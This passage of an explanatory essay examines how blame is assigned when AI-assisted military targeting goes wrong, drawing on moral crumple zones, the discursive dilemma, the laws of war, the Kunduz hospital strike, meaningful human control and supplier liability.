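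Thompson's approach suits the grain store better than the responsibility gap does, because several people could have acted differently. But he accepts that the harm an organization does can exceed everything its members individually deserve blame for.

AI makes the problem of many hands harder by adding people whom the military does not employ and may never meet, such as the supplier's engineers and the workers who labeled the training images.

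### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone," a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water, so they shut off pumps they should have left running. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed "human error," meaning the operators.

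In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. The warning then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. All 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but American headlines focused on those mistakes and gave little space to the plane's design or to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft.

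Elish studied how the public and the press assign blame and did not examine legal liability. Elish chose only a few cases, and one is a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

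In the grain store case, the analyst is the likely crumple zone. The log shows who clicked "confirm" and when, but not that the software had filed the crucial report under another building. A commander could also become one if officials keep repeating that a human makes every decision. Officials called the Minab strike "human error" regardless of what investigators might find about the software, which fits the pattern Elish describes.

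However, someone who meets the working test for judgment, because they had evidence of their own, real alternatives and an effect on the outcome, can fairly be blamed for what they did. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, those commanders were not scapegoats.

### A strike that everyone would have refused

A group can also order a strike that no member supports. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each consider three questions about the warehouse, and each would strike only if all three answers were yes:

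| | Is it an ammunition store? | Do the law and the rules of engagement allow strikes on such stores here? | Would the civilian harm be proportionate? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commander | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for the strike and a majority rejects the strike itself. The group will therefore strike the warehouse if it votes on the reasons and follows the result, but not if it votes directly on the strike.

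List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their own example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They also prove that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike, and treats all questions alike.

The theorem doesn't apply to a targeting chain, because the chain doesn't treat its members alike. Nobody votes, and each specialist certifies one premise. But the outcome can be the same. In the table, the analyst certifies that the building is an ammunition store, the lawyer certifies that the rules allow the strike, and the commander judges the harm proportionate. All three say yes, so the strike goes ahead, although each would have refused it if asked to judge the whole case.

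That isn't always a mistake. List (2005) distinguishes making a group's judgments consistent from making them true, and specialists can help with the second. Suppose three generalists are each right 70 percent of the time on every question, with independent errors. A majority of them will be right on a given question 78 percent of the time, and on all three questions 48 percent of the time. Three specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time on their own question will get all three right 73 percent of the time. So a chain may be more accurate if the lawyer's untrained opinion of a satellite image doesn't count.

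Ignoring a lawyer who once worked in the targeted port and remembers the grain trucks would be a mistake. Before approval, staff could ask everyone who certified a fact behind the strike whether, given everything they know, they would carry it out. If most say no, the file would go back with their reasons. This would take seconds for most files. A classifier that labels buildings does not assess the strike as a whole, so a force that replaces an analyst with one loses a person who might have objected.

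Dividing the premises among three people also makes blame harder to assign. After the strike, each can truthfully say that they certified only their own part and would have refused the strike as a whole. That excuse is much weaker if someone asked them beforehand whether they approved of the whole strike.

### What the law requires

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack," so it can reach people earlier in the chain than the approver. Different rules bind different parties:

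| Rules | Whom they bind |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | The states that ratified it, including Britain and Australia but not the United States, Israel or Iran |
| Customary law of war, which includes the duty to verify | All states |
| Rome Statute | Individuals, mainly for crimes by citizens of member states or on their territory. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members |
| Uniform Code of Military Justice | Members of the US armed forces |

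What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew under fire can do less than a staff with weeks to plan a strike. The answer is less clear when a force creates its own shortage. If a commander assigns 20 people to review 1,000 targets a day, each reviewer may have only five minutes per check. But the commander could have assigned more people or attacked fewer targets, so the shortage should not be much of an excuse for the force as a whole.

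Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless devastation of northern Norway, because he had honestly expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. That test is hard to apply to the grain store case, because the report about the merchant was in the force's own system but under the wrong building. The analyst may have used the available information reasonably even though the force did not.

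An honest mistake of fact usually prevents a conviction for a war crime, because most war crimes require intent, but it doesn't by itself make a strike lawful. According to Just Security, the American approach also requires a good-faith belief to be reasonable, and a sincere but negligent belief may only reduce culpability. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate violation.

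Legal sources disagree about whether recklessness, or knowingly running an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. Human Rights Watch writes that serious violations committed "deliberately or recklessly" are war crimes. Just Security reads the Rome Statute as requiring intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not simple negligence, in its 2003 case. A commander who ignores a warning that the records are years old may be reckless without intending to hit a school, so the choice of standard could decide the case.

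American military law sets a lower bar. Article 92 of the Uniform Code makes it a crime for service members to neglect a duty that they knew or should have known they had. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant to hit civilians, but they do have to identify a duty and the person who had it. If no order told the analyst to search for reports filed under nearby buildings, it is hard to show that the analyst neglected a duty by not searching.

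A state can be responsible for violating the laws of war even if no individual is found guilty. Human Rights Watch points out that a responsible government must make full reparation, and must investigate and appropriately prosecute war crimes by its own forces. Using AI doesn't change these duties, but victims have trouble enforcing them because foreigners harmed in combat can rarely sue the United States in its own courts.

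### The Kunduz hospital

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The attack killed 42 people. The intended target was an insurgent-controlled building about 400 meters away. No AI took part, so the case shows how the American military assigns responsibility when the errors come from people and ordinary equipment.

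General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence to reporters in November 2015. The aircraft's targeting system first directed the crew to an open field, so they reasonably doubted it and looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received. They settled on the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description, with disastrous results.

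US Central Command (CENTCOM 2016) reported that investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment. Fatigue and the pace of operations also contributed. The investigators identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant action. Campbell dealt with twelve of them. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, considered the cases of five who had returned to the United States, including one whom Campbell had already removed from command.

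The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counseling and retraining. Votel also ordered boards to review the flight certification of three aircrew members. These measures could stall or end careers, but nobody faced a court martial, according to The Recorder (2016).

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM said this was not a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts" and nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016) reports that MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an international investigation.

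The lack of intent explains why the military brought no war crimes charges, but not why nobody was charged with dereliction, which requires only negligence. Commanders have discretion over such charges, and they chose administrative penalties. That choice is defensible, because prison would be hard to justify for sixteen people who each made a modest error in the dark. But it left commanders from the same military to decide what the errors deserved, and no court tested their reasoning in public.

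Kunduz looks like a case of many hands. Investigators easily found people who had contributed, so there was no responsibility gap. The aircrew did not become a pure crumple zone either, since a general was also penalized and the account included equipment failures. CENTCOM published the investigation within seven months, with the names removed, but the report on Minab is still withheld.

The government did not accept criminal guilt, but it approved $5.7 million to rebuild the facility and made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families. Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm, received $3,000 and called it "insulting," according to WGBH. The military also began loading the no-strike list into its aircraft before takeoff so that crews would depend less on a working radio link, a change that may have protected more people than a court martial would have.

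### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many diplomats and campaigners demand "meaningful human control," a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularized in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a more exact meaning with two conditions:

- Tracking: the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
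- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The grain store strike fails on tracking because everyone involved cared whether the building held grain or ammunition, but the chain did not respond to the difference. It probably fails on tracing too, because that condition requires one person to have the understanding that was split between the engineer and the commander. The engineer knew how often the software misplaced reports, but not that analysts had five minutes per file. The commander knew the pace but may never have seen the error rate.

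A human at the last step doesn't guarantee either condition. According to Wood and Rebera, people may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every relevant step, or may be too slow to intervene.

People who want a human to approve every attack find the two conditions too permissive, since a very reliable autonomous weapon might meet them with nobody watching. Other critics ask whose reasons the system should track. Software that applied a limit of 20 civilian deaths would track the reasons of the officers who set it, even if those reasons were bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only relevant moral reasons count, but people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the operator and overlooks the control that militaries exercise earlier in targeting. The United States has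 resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks and prefers the "appropriate levels of human judgment" of Directive 3000.09.

These objections make the two conditions a poor legal standard. The conditions are still useful for examining a particular chain, because they show that the engineer and the commander need to talk.

### What a supplier can pass on to the user

A company that sells targeting software can argue that responsibility lies with the user, because the military chooses the targets, sets the rules and gives the order. Matthias's account of the manual supports this, and so does Sparrow, who argues that manufacturers who have made clear that a system may attack the wrong targets can no longer be held responsible when it does, because the people who use it anyway have accepted the risk.

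American law gives suppliers similar protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed, the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over the design of military equipment. A supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

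How much responsibility a warning transfers to the user depends on whether the user can act on it. Suppose the software misplaces 11 percent of reports from crowded ports and 1 percent of all others. If one report in ten comes from a crowded port, the overall error rate is 2 percent, as the manual states. An analyst who relied on that figure when working on a port would badly underestimate the risk, and an engineer who knew about the difference but published only the average would share the blame for the grain store.

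The argument also assumes that the supplier hands over a finished product. Palantir and the Pentagon made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, and staff have had models retrained overnight. A supplier that keeps changing the software during a war can't rely on a warning about an earlier version. Unless the company and the military agree on who tests each update, each may assume that the other does it.

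### Named owners and better logs

Thompson would address the problem of many hands by making named people responsible for how an organization works before anything goes wrong. He criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals, because later officials then learn less about what their own jobs require. He would appoint overseers to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this, it is clear whom to blame, even when many other people contributed to the disaster. They must be independent and know the organization well, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organization from friends inside it.

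A targeting staff could apply this to each step and keep a log that supports it. For the grain store, it might look like this:

| Step | What the named owner answers for | What the log should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports to buildings | Testing the current version in this kind of place | Software version, test date and error rate |
| Identifying the building | Checking the label against the original reports | Which reports the analyst opened, and any doubts |
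| Estimating civilian harm | The number of people present at that hour | The source and date of the figure |
| Legal advice | The legal conclusion | Which facts the lawyer took on trust |
| Approval | The decision, and the time and staff for the earlier steps | What the commander's screen showed, and for how long |

The approval row matters most for fairness because it makes the commander accountable for the analyst's five-minute limit. The table would also define the duties that a dereliction charge requires in a military court.

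A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and that dozens of countries have endorsed, calls for documentation that defense personnel can audit, but it doesn't require a named person for every step. Just Security argues that a human must remain accountable "at the point of approval," which would not cover the owner of the matching software.

A detailed log can also make unfair blame easier. If it records the analyst's clicks but not what the software displayed, every error will look like the analyst's. People who expect punishment for every recorded mistake may also stop writing down their doubts. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA program have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A targeting staff could offer similar protection to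 analysts who report accepting a wrong label, and punish only people who hide a doubt or skip a required check.
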